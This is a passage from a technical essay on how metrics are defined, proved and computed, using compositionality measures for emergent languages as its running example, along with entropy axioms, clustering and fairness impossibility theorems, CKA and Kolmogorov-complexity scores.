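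Under the simple convention, the language that mentions only color gets the same score as B, 0.625. Yet a receiver who knew B could identify every object, while a receiver who knew the color-only language could never tell a circle from a square. B's score therefore doesn't mean that it identifies five eighths of anything.

### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas's tree reconstruction error, or TRE, is the closest of the four to Montague's condition. It measures how badly the condition fails for the best possible choice of pieces. The researcher first writes down the structure of each object, such as ⟨red, circle⟩, and then chooses a distance δ and a composition function *. Each basic concept gets an unknown vector η. A search finds the vectors whose combinations come closest to the actual messages, and TRE is the average distance that remains:

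TRE = min over η of (1/n) Σ_i δ(f(x_i), f̂_η(x_i))

where f̂_η(x_i) is the message built from the pieces, for example η_red * η_circle. Lower is better, and 0 means that the condition holds exactly.

To do this with letters, we write each letter as a "one-hot" vector, a list of four numbers with a single 1, so that a is 1000 and c is 0010. The message ac becomes 1000 0010. The operation * is ordinary addition, and δ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, so one wrong letter adds 2 to the distance. For A, we represent "red" as 1000 0000 and "circle" as 0000 0010, and treat "blue" and "square" similarly. The sums reproduce every message, so TRE is 0.

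For B, the shape vectors can reproduce the first letter exactly, but no choice of vectors can reproduce the second. The number in the second letter's "c" slot should be 1 for the red circle and the blue square, and 0 for the other two objects. Each prediction is a color number plus a shape number. The predictions for the red circle and blue square must therefore have the same total as those for the red square and blue circle, since each pair contains both colors and both shapes. The correct totals are 2 and 0, so the errors must add up to at least 2. The same is true of the "d" slot, so the total error is at least 4 over four objects, or 1 per object. Predicting half a c and half a d every time achieves that minimum, so B's TRE is 1.

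C gets a perfect TRE of 0 because every sum is aa when both colors stand for a in the first position and both shapes stand for a in the second. This score is correct, since C satisfies Montague's condition, which doesn't require different objects to have different messages. TRE therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether the language conveys anything.

The choice of composition function matters more than the choice of distance. If red and circle are numbered 0 and blue and square are numbered 1, B's second letter is c when the object's two numbers have an even sum and d when the sum is odd. If * is addition modulo 2, pieces exist that reproduce B exactly, and its TRE drops from 1 to 0. As Andreas points out, allowing any composition function would give every unambiguous code a perfect score. When Korbak and colleagues let a small neural network learn the composition function, even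 random codes had low error. Addition and a learned linear function gave similar scores and didn't have this problem.

### Is language B compositional?

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | undefined |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Context independence (symbol anywhere in message) | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
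| TRE (addition, L1 distance; 0 is best) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The measures agree about A. B looks worse than unstructured by topographic similarity and about half compositional by disentanglement. Its TRE depends on which kinds of addition are allowed.

Part of the disagreement is about what "compositionality" should cover. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) uses "naïve compositionality" for codes in which each symbol refers to its part of the input independently of the other symbols. B isn't naïvely compositional, since c means "red" after a but "blue" after b. Human languages aren't either. Korbak and colleagues give the example of "good", which contributes something different to "good cook" than to "good climber". They designed test codes around cases like this, including one that resembles B.

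Four objects are also too few to tell a rule from an arbitrary code, and no measure can fix that. A letter can divide them into two pairs in only three ways: by color, by shape, or by B's odd pairing, which puts the red circle with the blue square. A two-letter code that gives every object its own message needs a different division for each letter. There are six ordered choices of divisions and four ways to assign the letters in each, which gives all 24 of the unambiguous codes that Ren, Guo and colleagues counted. The 16 non-compositional codes all use the odd pairing for one letter.

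So each of the 24 codes gets exactly the same scores as either A or B. Someone who found B in an experiment could not tell whether the agents had learned a rule about pairings or had matched messages to objects at random. Finding A would be weak evidence too, because a third of all unambiguous codes score perfectly. This problem shrinks quickly as the number of objects grows. With three colors, three shapes and three letters for each position, only 1 in 5,040 unambiguous codes is compositional in the way A is.

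The measures still disagree when there are more objects. Chaabouni and colleagues constructed three languages for 16 objects, each with three-symbol messages and no ambiguity. Two of them had the same topographic similarity, 0.75, but one had a posdis of 0.79 and a bosdis of 0.13, while the other had a posdis of 0.43 and a bosdis of 1. The third had a posdis of 1 and a topographic similarity of 0.82. Its topographic similarity was below 1 only because it used two symbols to express one attribute, which arguably has nothing to do with compositionality.

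The same happened with languages that neural networks developed. Across all of Chaabouni and colleagues' successful training runs, the rank correlation was 0.08 between topographic similarity and posdis, 0.38 between topographic similarity and bosdis, and 0.31 between posdis and bosdis. All three were statistically significant, which they found reassuring. But a correlation of 0.08 leaves more than 99% of the variation in one set of ranks unexplained by the other, so readers of a paper that reports only topographic similarity or only posdis learn very little about the other measure.

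Language models can also arrive at codes like B. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) describes a signalling game between two language models from different companies. The models' weights were fixed, and only their prompts and a short memory of past rounds could change. In one version, each of the 216 objects was a string of three letters, with six possible values for each letter, and each message was eight binary symbols long. Giving each letter its own block of symbols would have taken nine. In some runs, with extra help from the experimenters, the models settled on a place value code instead, which treats the whole object as a single number in base six.

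In the simplest version of such a code, an object with the digits 3, 3, 1 is number 127, or 01111111 in binary. If the last digit becomes 2, the number is 128, or 10000000, so all eight symbols of the message change when one digit of the object does. The code follows a one-line rule that also covers objects the models never saw during the game, but a measure based on similar objects having similar messages will count pairs like this one as disorder.

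### Finding the pieces before measuring them

Disentanglement and context independence treat single symbols as the units of meaning, and the other measures don't identify the units. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, October 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for the units first, called CSAR for "count, select, ablate, repeat". These units are morphemes, the smallest pieces of a language that carry meaning, such as "walk" and "-ed" in "walked".

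CSAR starts from a list of messages and the properties that each one describes. It counts how often each run of consecutive symbols occurs with each combination of properties, and weights each pair by mutual information, which measures how much the presence of the run reveals about the presence of the properties. It selects the pair with the highest weight, removes that pair wherever it occurs, and repeats the process on what remains.

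In language A, the letter a is present exactly when the object is red, so the pair a–red has a weight of 1 bit. The whole message ac matches "red circle" just as reliably, but that pair has a weight of only 0.81 bits because it occurs for one object in four. The algorithm therefore selects a–red first, removes it, and then finds b–blue, c–circle and d–square. In B it finds a–circle and b–square, again with a weight of 1 bit each. The remaining letters, c and d, each occur once with red and once with blue, so those pairs have a weight of zero. In C every pair has a weight of zero from the start. The output for B is more useful than a score of 0.5 because it shows which half of the language is regular.

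Nobody knows the true morphemes of an emergent language, so Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on artificial languages generated from known morphemes. It recovered pairs of form and meaning much better than two alignment methods from machine translation. It did worst with small samples, overlapping forms and non-compositional mappings. They also tested it on English image captions, where it paired "stop sign" with stop signs and "skier" with a person plus skis.

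In the emergent languages examined, morphemes averaged between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols long. In one, the symbol 32 meant "circle", while "not gray" was 3 followed by 6 and "not blue" was 7 followed by 7. A measure that assumes one symbol per concept will miss two-symbol morphemes like these.

The number of properties per morpheme is another measure of compositionality. Morphemes should stand for one property each in a compositional language and for several in a language of unanalyzable messages. The five emergent languages averaged between 1.01 and 1.55, which suggests they are fairly compositional. But the language with the lowest average, 1.01, also had the lowest topographic similarity, 0.04, and the one with the highest average had the highest, 0.39. Boldt and Mortensen see no obvious correlation between the two measures. If both measured compositionality, their rank correlation should be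 negative. It is 0.7, although five languages could easily produce that value by chance.

CSAR never revisits a choice, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. Like the four measures, it also requires someone to have already broken the meanings into properties.

### Reporting several measures together

Some papers from 2026 report several measures, and the differences between the scores can be more informative than any one score. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, trained agents first on single concepts and then on combinations of them. On a set of artificial objects with five attributes, the agents identified every target correctly. Their language had a context independence of 1.00 and a bosdis of 0.98, but a posdis of only 0.05. These agents send their symbols as an unordered bag, much like the version of A with two messages reversed. Someone who computed only posdis would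 conclude that the language had almost no structure.

The same paper has an example of the opposite error. One of its datasets consists of QR codes, whose squares don't divide into visible attributes. Agents trained on it without the first stage were right 98% of the time, and their messages scored 0.94 on adjusted mutual information, which compares whole messages with whole descriptions and corrects for chance matches. Posdis, bosdis and context independence were all 0.01 or less. A lookup table with a separate entry for each description would produce this pattern. Adjusted mutual information is a reasonable measure of whether messages identify descriptions, but it can't show whether the messages have parts.

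*Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of neural networks in which each network learns a language from the one before it and then teaches the next. It measures two different properties, compositionality and stability, which is the share of meanings for which pupil and teacher use the same signal. When some parts of the meanings were much more frequent than others, compositionality stayed around 0.4 and stability close to zero. The compositionality score alone would not have revealed that each generation was failing to learn its teacher's language.

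Their third measure is expressivity, the number of distinct signals in use divided by the number possible. TRE has no such measure to accompany it. A and B both have an expressivity of 1, and C has 0.25. De Ponte and colleagues' own compositionality measure, which is based on the one signal position that best predicts each part of the meaning, gives 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The language that mentions only color also gets 0.5 for compositionality, but it uses only two of the four possible messages, so its expressivity is 0.5, compared with 1 for B.

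## What can be proved about a metric

Scoring small languages by hand shows how a measure behaves on those languages, but a theorem can cover every language or every possible formula. Some theorems show that only one formula satisfies a set of conditions that a measure ought to meet, and others show that no formula can satisfy such a set. A third kind shows how an already chosen formula behaves.

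### Conditions that only one formula meets

The best-known uniqueness theorem is about entropy. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon set out three requirements for a measure of uncertainty, H, before giving a formula for it. H should change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. When all outcomes are equally likely, H should grow with the number of outcomes. If a choice is split into two stages, H for the whole choice should equal H for the first stage plus H for the second, weighted by the probability that the second stage happens.

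Shannon illustrated this last condition, often called grouping, with three outcomes that have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One way to produce them is to flip a fair coin, stop on heads, and on tails choose between the other two outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The second choice happens half the time, so

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

Entropy passes, since 1.459 = 1 + ½ × 0.918. Shannon proved that no other formula does, apart from entropy measured in different units.

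The proof starts with equally likely outcomes. Let A(n) be the uncertainty when there are n of them. Choosing one of eight is the same as making three two-way choices, so A(8) = 3A(2), and in general A(sᵐ) = mA(s). Logarithms have this property. To see why only logarithms do, compare A(3) with A(2). Since 3⁵ = 243 lies between 2⁷ = 128 and 2⁸ = 256, and A grows with n, 5A(3) must lie between 7A(2) and 8A(2). So A(3) is between 1.4 and 1.6 times A(2). Using 3¹⁰⁰ instead narrows the range to between 1.58 and 1.59, and with higher powers the bounds converge to log₂ 3, which is about 1.585. The same argument works for any two numbers, so A(n) must be a constant times log n.

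Grouping determines H for unequal probabilities. Suppose there are six equally likely tickets, three marked X, two marked Y and one marked Z. Drawing a ticket is the same as drawing a letter and then one of the tickets with that letter, so log₂ 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log₂ 3 + ⅓ log₂ 2. Solving for H again gives 1.459 bits. The same method works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to irrational ones.

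*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that continuity and a general form of grouping are enough to fix the formula for Shannon entropy up to a constant factor. A different grouping condition gives a different formula. One example is 1 − Σ pᵢ², the probability that two independent draws give different outcomes, which is 0.611 for Shannon's example. The first stage contributes 0.5. The second stage has a value of 0.444 but matters only if both draws reach it, so its weight is ¼ rather than ½, and the total is 0.5 + ¼ × 0.444 = 0.611. This formula belongs to a family called Tsallis entropies. *A generalized Faddeev's axiom and the uniqueness theorem for Tsallis entropy* proves a uniqueness theorem for that family from a modified grouping condition.

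The two formulas can rank languages in opposite orders. Suppose one language uses two messages equally often, while another uses one message 75% of the time and ten others 2.5% of the time each. The second language has the higher Shannon entropy (1.64 bits against 1), but two random messages are more likely to differ in the first (50% against 43%). Both formulas are reasonable measures of how varied the messages are, and each is supported by a theorem. Weaker conditions don't help to choose between them. According to *On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* (2022), the Tsallis and Rényi families of entropies are both continuous, reach their maximum when all outcomes are equally likely, and don't change when impossible outcomes are added.

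Shannon wrote that his theorem was "in no way necessary" for his theory and that the real justification for his definitions lay in their implications. One implication is that entropy sets the limit on how far a message can be compressed, which is a good reason to use entropy for questions about compression.

### Conditions that no formula meets

A clustering algorithm uses the distances between points to sort them into groups. *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proves that no such algorithm can satisfy all three of the following conditions, although each seems reasonable. Scale invariance means that switching from miles to kilometers doesn't change the groups. Richness means that every possible grouping is the output for some set of distances. Consistency means that the groups stay the same if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups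 move further apart.

By richness, some set of distances makes the algorithm put every point in its own group, and another set makes it group the points differently. We can multiply the second set by a number large enough that each distance exceeds the matching distance in the first. Going from the first set to this enlarged set only moves separate groups further apart, so by consistency the algorithm must still put every point in its own group. But by scale invariance it must group the points as it did before the second set was enlarged, which is a contradiction.

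Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, attributed this result to the consistency condition and rejected some readers' conclusion that nobody can define clustering. Their example has six tight groups of points. Moving some groups further apart can leave three well-separated pairs. The six-way grouping is no worse than before, but three large groups now look like a better description. Kleinberg's condition forbids the algorithm from switching from six groups to three.

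Ackerman and Ben-David therefore applied the conditions to a score for groupings instead of to an algorithm. Consistency then requires only that such a change not make that grouping's score worse, so other groupings may improve more. They showed that the three revised conditions are compatible by giving a score that satisfies them all, Relative Margin, which is intended for groups built around central points. It is computed by picking a center for each group, dividing each remaining point's distance to the nearest center by its distance to the second nearest, and averaging the results. Lower scores are better. For points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, grouped as {0, 1} and {10, 11} with centers at 1 and 10, both ratios are 1/10, so the score is 0.1. Moving the right-hand pair to 20 and 21 improves the score to 0.05.

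The dispute over the COMPAS risk scores led to impossibility theorems that are harder to escape. Northpointe's defense rested on precision, the share of people labeled high risk who are later rearrested. ProPublica's objection was about the false positive rate, the share of people not rearrested whom the program had labeled high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two with an equation:

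false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who are rearrested, and the miss rate is the share of rearrested people whom the program labeled low risk.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. The program has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
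|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested and labeled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| All labeled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labeled high risk but not rearrested | 100 | 40 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Among people who will not be rearrested, those in group 1 are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in group 2. The designers could lower group 1's false positive rate to 0.05 without changing its precision, but its miss rate would rise to 0.8. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as some remain and the base rates differ, the two groups cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and miss rate.

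In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica found it was nearly twice as high. The miss rate was lower for Black defendants, which raises the ratio further.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities instead of labels. Their first condition is calibration, which requires, for example, that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive cases (here, to be rearrested). The other two, the balance conditions, require positive cases to have the same average score in both groups, and negative cases to do so as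 well.

Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positive cases and x that of its negative cases. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). With a base rate of 0.5, x must equal 1 − y. With a base rate of 0.2, x must equal (1 − y)/4. Two groups with these base rates can have the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. The same is true of any two different base rates.

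Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The reply to the clustering theorem doesn't carry over easily to this one. Ackerman and Ben-David could drop part of the consistency condition because few people would want that part on reflection, whereas calibration and balance each have defenders who want exactly what the condition requires. Kleinberg and colleagues don't say which condition to give up, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The theorems do rule out the common hope that a cleverer algorithm will satisfy everybody.

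Other impossibility results matter less in practice because approximately meeting the conditions is good enough. If 90% of cases are negative, a yes-or-no classifier that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90%, while one that flips a coin has an expected accuracy of 50%, although neither has learned anything. A measure has a constant baseline if all such uninformed guessing gets the same expected score. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) proves that no measure can have an exactly constant baseline, improve whenever a classifier corrects a mistake, and also be a mathematical distance. Correlation Distance meets the last two conditions exactly and the first approximately. It is the arccosine of the correlation between predicted and true labels, divided by π.

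A single score for a whole system can also hide which part of it is weak. Suppose an AI system finds documents and then writes an answer from them, and its score is the average of how well it does the two jobs. A score of 0.7 could mean 0.9 for finding and 0.5 for writing, or the reverse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that no continuous score that rises with quality, whether or not it is an average, can fully diagnose a system with two or more such components. An engineer can still use such a score for a rule like "release it if it scores above 0.8", but can't tell from a 0.7 what to fix. Adding more scores helps only if they respond to different components, so five versions of answer accuracy would leave the same problem.

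### Theorems about a formula already in use

Andreas proved three things about tree reconstruction error (TRE), which measures the error that remains when a language's messages are rebuilt from the best choice of pieces. The first is that TRE is zero for every object exactly when Montague's condition holds for some choice of pieces. The proof is short because a distance of zero means the rebuilt message and the real one are identical.

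This theorem establishes what a score of zero means, but not how to interpret the size of other scores. Two example languages from Andreas's experiments score 4.30 and 2.96. The theorem implies that neither is perfectly compositional under his rule for combining pieces, but not that the gap of 1.34 is large, or that a language with a score halfway to zero is halfway to being perfectly compositional. Pairs of agents using the two languages earned nearly the same reward on new objects, 0.61 and 0.59.

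Andreas's second result is that if the researcher may choose any rule for combining pieces, and every object has its own description in terms of parts, some rule always brings TRE down to zero. For language B, one could give "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" four different pieces and define the rule as a table in which the pieces for red and circle make ac, those for red and square make bd, and so on. Such a table also works for a random code, and even for a code that gives several objects the same message. The pieces must be different, because if "red" and "blue" had the same piece, the table would have only one entry for both circles.

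Each object must also have its own description. If two photographs are both described as "red circle" but the sender uses a different message for each, no rule can reproduce both messages from the same two pieces. TRE would then be above zero, though the problem might be that the description omitted size.

The third result connects TRE with topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects get similar messages. Let Δ be the number of parts in which two objects differ, and suppose that every message is within ε of its rebuilt version. Then, under some conditions,

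distance between messages ≤ Δ + 2ε

The conditions keep the units comparable. Any two pieces are at most 1 apart, each piece is at most 1 from an "empty" piece that adds nothing, and combining pieces can't magnify the distances between them. The proof connects the two real messages in three steps. Each real message is at most ε from its rebuilt version, and the two rebuilt versions are at most Δ apart.

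The theorem's conditions hold for languages A and B if each wrong letter adds 1 to the distance instead of the 2 used earlier. Language A has no reconstruction error, so the messages for a red circle and a blue circle can be at most 1 apart. This limit is informative because two-letter messages can be 2 apart. In language B, every message is 0.5 from its rebuilt version, so the limit for objects that differ in one part rises to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Two-letter messages can never be more than 2 apart, so the theorem adds no useful constraint on B.

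The bound also works in only one direction, so low TRE doesn't guarantee high topographic similarity. Low TRE prevents messages for similar objects from being far apart, but it allows messages for very different objects to be close together. In Andreas's arithmetic example, the message for an expression is its result, so 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both get 5, although they have no number in common. This code is perfectly compositional, with addition as the rule, but the distance between two results is a poor measure of how different the expressions are.

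Researchers who compare the insides of two neural networks must also decide which differences to ignore. They usually show both networks the same n examples and record how strongly each neuron in a layer responds. This produces a table for each network, called a representation, with n rows and one column per neuron. A similarity index turns two such tables into one number.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that an index that ignores invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as there are examples, provided that no example's row is a linear combination of the others. An invertible linear map mixes and rescales the columns in a way that can be undone. Ignoring such maps is a natural proposal because the next layer could undo them by adjusting its weights, leaving the network's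 output the same. But under the conditions of the proof, some invertible map turns any such table into any other, so the index has to give them all the same score.

Three neurons and three pictures are enough to show the problem:

| Picture | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First cat | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Second cat | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Truck | 0, 0, 10 | 10, 1, 0 |

Network 1 responds almost identically to the two cats, while network 2 responds almost identically to a cat and a truck. Because an invertible map connects their tables of responses, the index must be the same for networks 1 and 2 as for network 1 compared with itself. Testing on more pictures than neurons avoids this, but some layers, especially in image networks, have more neurons than there are pictures in the whole training set.

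Kornblith and colleagues proposed ignoring less. Their index, centered kernel alignment or CKA, ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, none of which changes the relative distances between examples. It also ignores the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. In its simplest form, for tables X and Y with each column's average subtracted,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the pictures above, it gives about 0.26 instead of 1.

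Another of their reasons for not ignoring every invertible map is that some of these maps affect training. Stretching the inputs in one direction changes what a network learns first, whereas rotating them makes no difference in simple cases. Networks trained from different random starting points also tend to agree about which directions have the most variation, and an index that ignores stretching discards that agreement.

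### Does a proof make a metric valid?

Papers sometimes offer theorems like these as a reason to trust a metric. *POUR* (2025), which presents a method for making a trained network forget part of what it learned, justifies its use of CKA by proving that the score is unchanged by rotation and rescaling and that the score depends only on how the examples relate to one another. It concludes that the second property explains why CKA reliably measures whether representations are equivalent.

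The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion also assumes that two representations are equivalent, in the sense that matters, whenever their examples relate to one another in the same way. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves CKA unchanged, because reordering columns is one of the maps it ignores. But the shuffle destroys the images' spatial structure, so a later layer that detects edges among neighboring pixels would no longer work. Conversely, discarding irrelevant columns can lower CKA without making the representation less useful. Kornblith and colleagues' theorem gives a strong reason not to ignore every invertible map when layers are wide, but it doesn't show that rotations are exactly the right maps to ignore.

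An index with many proven properties can still be unsuitable for a particular comparison. According to *The Geometry of Updates* (2026), CKA measures how the features of one network vary with those of another, while the geometry of training updates depends on how features vary within each network. A researcher who wants to know how two networks would respond to further training could therefore need a different index.

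In general, a proof connects a formula with a precise formulation of a property. It cannot show that the formulation captures the ordinary meaning of the word, which is a separate premise. A defender of axioms could reply that the axioms supply this premise. If everyone agrees that a measure of uncertainty must satisfy Shannon's conditions, and only entropy satisfies them, then entropy measures uncertainty.

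This is a good argument when the agreement is real, but the clustering theorem shows how easily people can be wrong about it. Kleinberg's three conditions each seemed obvious, but together they are contradictory. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) distinguishes properties that researchers consider self-evidently desirable, such as a constant baseline, from requirements that come from the problem they want to solve. In medical diagnosis, for example, one such requirement is how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm, which a doctor can't derive from axioms.

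Axioms can be compatible and still admit measures that make no sense. Ackerman and Ben-David described a score that equals Relative Margin when two particular points are in the same group and twice Relative Margin when they aren't. It satisfies all three of their revised conditions, although no sensible measure would depend on the identity of two points. They excluded it by adding a fourth condition, which requires groupings that differ only in the points' identities to get the same score. They also admitted that, without an independent definition of clustering, they could not prove that their list was complete. They could only check that familiar measures passed and that obviously bad ones failed.

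The most decisive use of proof is to reject a metric with a counterexample, though this also relies on judgments about examples. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) considers a score for logical reasoning that counts how often a language model endorses both a statement and its negation. A model that never commits gets the best possible score because it never contradicts itself. The paper also compares a model that assigns a probability of 0.05 to both a statement and its negation, and abstains, with one that assigns them 0.90 and 0.05, and commits. Both have a contradiction score of zero. Better data or computation won't separate them, so anyone measuring reasoning ability also has to report something else, such as how often the model answers and how often those answers are right.

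The same paper proves that its set of scores meets all the axioms it proposes. This is weaker evidence than the case against the contradiction score, because whoever writes the axioms can choose ones that their metric will pass. Readers can reject the contradiction score if they agree only that a model that always abstains is not the best reasoner, but to accept that the replacement measures reasoning, they would have to agree that the axioms leave nothing out.

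Even one case can be controversial, however. Language C has only one message, yet its TRE is perfect. Someone who thinks a compositional language must tell objects apart will see this as a counterexample, while someone who accepts Montague's condition will see it as the right answer. When Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents, many of the languages with low TRE were trivial ones like C, which largely explains why lower TRE tended to go with lower reward (a correlation of 0.57).

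## Computing a measure that cannot be evaluated exactly

Andreas defined tree reconstruction error (TRE) as the error that remains with the best possible choice of pieces. A person can find that choice by hand for four objects, but with thousands of objects and a complicated rule for combining pieces, a computer has to search for it and may find only a good one. The computed TRE is then too high by an unknown amount.

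Other formulations are harder to compute, for several different reasons. Each has a usual remedy, and each remedy costs something.

| Obstacle | Usual remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No program can compute the quantity | Use a practical compressor | The score depends on the compressor |
| There are too many cases | Sample the cases, or search only some | The search can miss the case that matters |
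| Nobody knows the right answers | Score labeled examples by a simple rule | The rule can ignore real consequences |
| There is too little data | Correct for bias, or assume a form for the data | The result is wrong if the assumptions fail |
| No formula captures the property | Borrow a trained network's features | The score inherits the network's blind spots |

### Quantities that no program can compute

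The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of "ab" repeated 5,000 times has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. For most random strings of that length, no program is much shorter than the string itself. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, which hardly matters for a long string but can be larger than the complexity of a short one.

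No program can calculate K(x) for every x. If one could, someone could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. This second program would be much shorter than a billion bits. (If it weren't, a larger threshold would fix that, since raising the threshold barely lengthens the program.) But it would print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print.

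Any file compressor gives an upper bound on K, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the original. A better compressor may lower the bound, but there is no general way to tell when the bound equals K.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, used Kolmogorov complexity to define how compositional a language is. If Z is a list of meanings and W is the list of messages that express them, the score is

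C = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

The score is high when the meanings are varied but easy to work out from the messages. With eight colors and eight shapes, there are 64 objects, and listing them takes 6 bits each, or 384 bits. In a language with one letter for color and one for shape, a reader who has the messages needs only a dictionary of 16 letters at 3 bits each, or 48 bits. The score is therefore about 384/48 = 8, ignoring the short program that applies the dictionary. An arbitrary code needs a separate entry for almost every object, so its score is close to 1. A language with only one message also scores 1, despite its perfect TRE, because the message gives no information about which object is meant.

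To estimate K(Z|W), Elmoznino and colleagues used prequential coding. A neural network receives one message at a time and assigns a probability to each object that the message might describe. Encoding the correct object takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network assigned to it, so a confident correct prediction takes almost no bits and a uniform guess among 64 objects takes 6. The network then trains on the correct object before it receives the next message. The estimate is the total number of bits over all the messages.

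They applied this to agents in a signalling game. Ordinary agents scored 1, the minimum. Agents scored higher under iterated learning, in which new networks repeatedly learn the language of their predecessors. These agents also had higher topographic similarity than the ordinary ones.

The score of 1 doesn't quite establish Elmoznino and colleagues' conclusion that the ordinary agents' messages were entirely arbitrary. K(Z) is known in this game, and apart from a fixed overhead the network can only overestimate K(Z|W), so the score can only be too low. A language whose rule the network failed to learn would also get a low score.

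Language B, extended to 64 objects, could be such a case. Its first letter would give the shape, and its second the sum of the color and shape numbers, modulo 8. A short program can implement that rule, so the exact score would be nearly as high as for the language with one letter per attribute. But a small network that learned the shapes and missed the modular addition would still need 3 bits to encode each color, and the estimate would stay below 2.

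The same paper has a more general definition for representations that come without messages, such as the activity inside a neural network. W is then whichever set of sentences gives the shortest total description of Z. Elmoznino and colleagues sketched a way to estimate this version but did not try it.

In a later paper, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, dropped the distinction between messages and meanings. They defined how much new structure appears when the parts of a single object come together. Their definition divides the shortest description of an object into a model, which holds its reusable patterns, and the remaining details. If x consists of parts a and b, with models m_a and m_b, the new structure in x is

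K(m_x | m_a, m_b)

which is the length of the shortest program that produces the model of the whole from the models of the parts.

The strings 40136125 and 70136203 each contain 0136 once, so naming that pattern would not shorten the description of either string alone. In the combined string it occurs twice, and a rule such as A → 0136 can shorten the description. The rule therefore appears only in the model of the combined string. If the models of both parts already used the same rules, or the parts had nothing in common, combining them would add almost no new structure. Repeating the calculation at every level, from short fragments up to the whole object, gives a profile of where structure appears.

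For strings, the researchers replaced the shortest description with the output of a greedy algorithm, which adds a rule only when it shortens the total. They estimated the new structure by how much of the whole's set of rules had no match among the parts' rules. They then searched for high-scoring strings to see whether these look compositional. The search started from 10,000 random strings of 128 symbols and ran for 2,000 generations. A comparison search rewarded total structure, measured by the length of the model. The strings evolved for compositional structure had more deeply nested patterns, despite having fewer and shorter rules.

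A similar search over small images took 600 generations. The high-scoring images had repeated motifs and consistent colors, whereas many of the comparison images were bands of unrelated colors.

This test is demanding in one respect, because if noise or plain repetition could earn high scores, thousands of generations of evolution would probably have produced them. But the algorithm that analyzed the evolved strings is closely related to the one that scored them, and the same general kind of neural network both drew the images and scored them. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish objectively, by looking at the images, whether they contain hierarchies. They also don't know how much the scores would change with a different compressor.

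### Too many cases to go through

Some quantities are computable in principle but take too long to compute in practice. A well-known example is integrated information, or Φ, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a measure of consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much information a system loses when it is cut in two at its weakest point. Finding that point means trying every cut, and a system of n elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 of them. That is 511 cuts for ten elements and about 4 × 10⁹⁰ for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Later versions of the theory require even more computation because they also compare subsets of the system.

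Sampling works well for measures that summarize many cases. Topographic similarity for 10,000 objects involves about 50 million pairs, but a random sample of 10,000 pairs will usually give the correlation to within about 0.02.

Sampling cuts at random works badly for Φ, which depends on a single cut. A partial search for a minimum can overestimate it but never underestimate it. Suppose ten elements form two tightly connected groups of five, with no connections between the groups. The true Φ is zero because separating the groups loses nothing. A researcher who tries 50 of the 511 cuts at random has only about a 10% chance of including that cut, and will otherwise conclude that the system is integrated.

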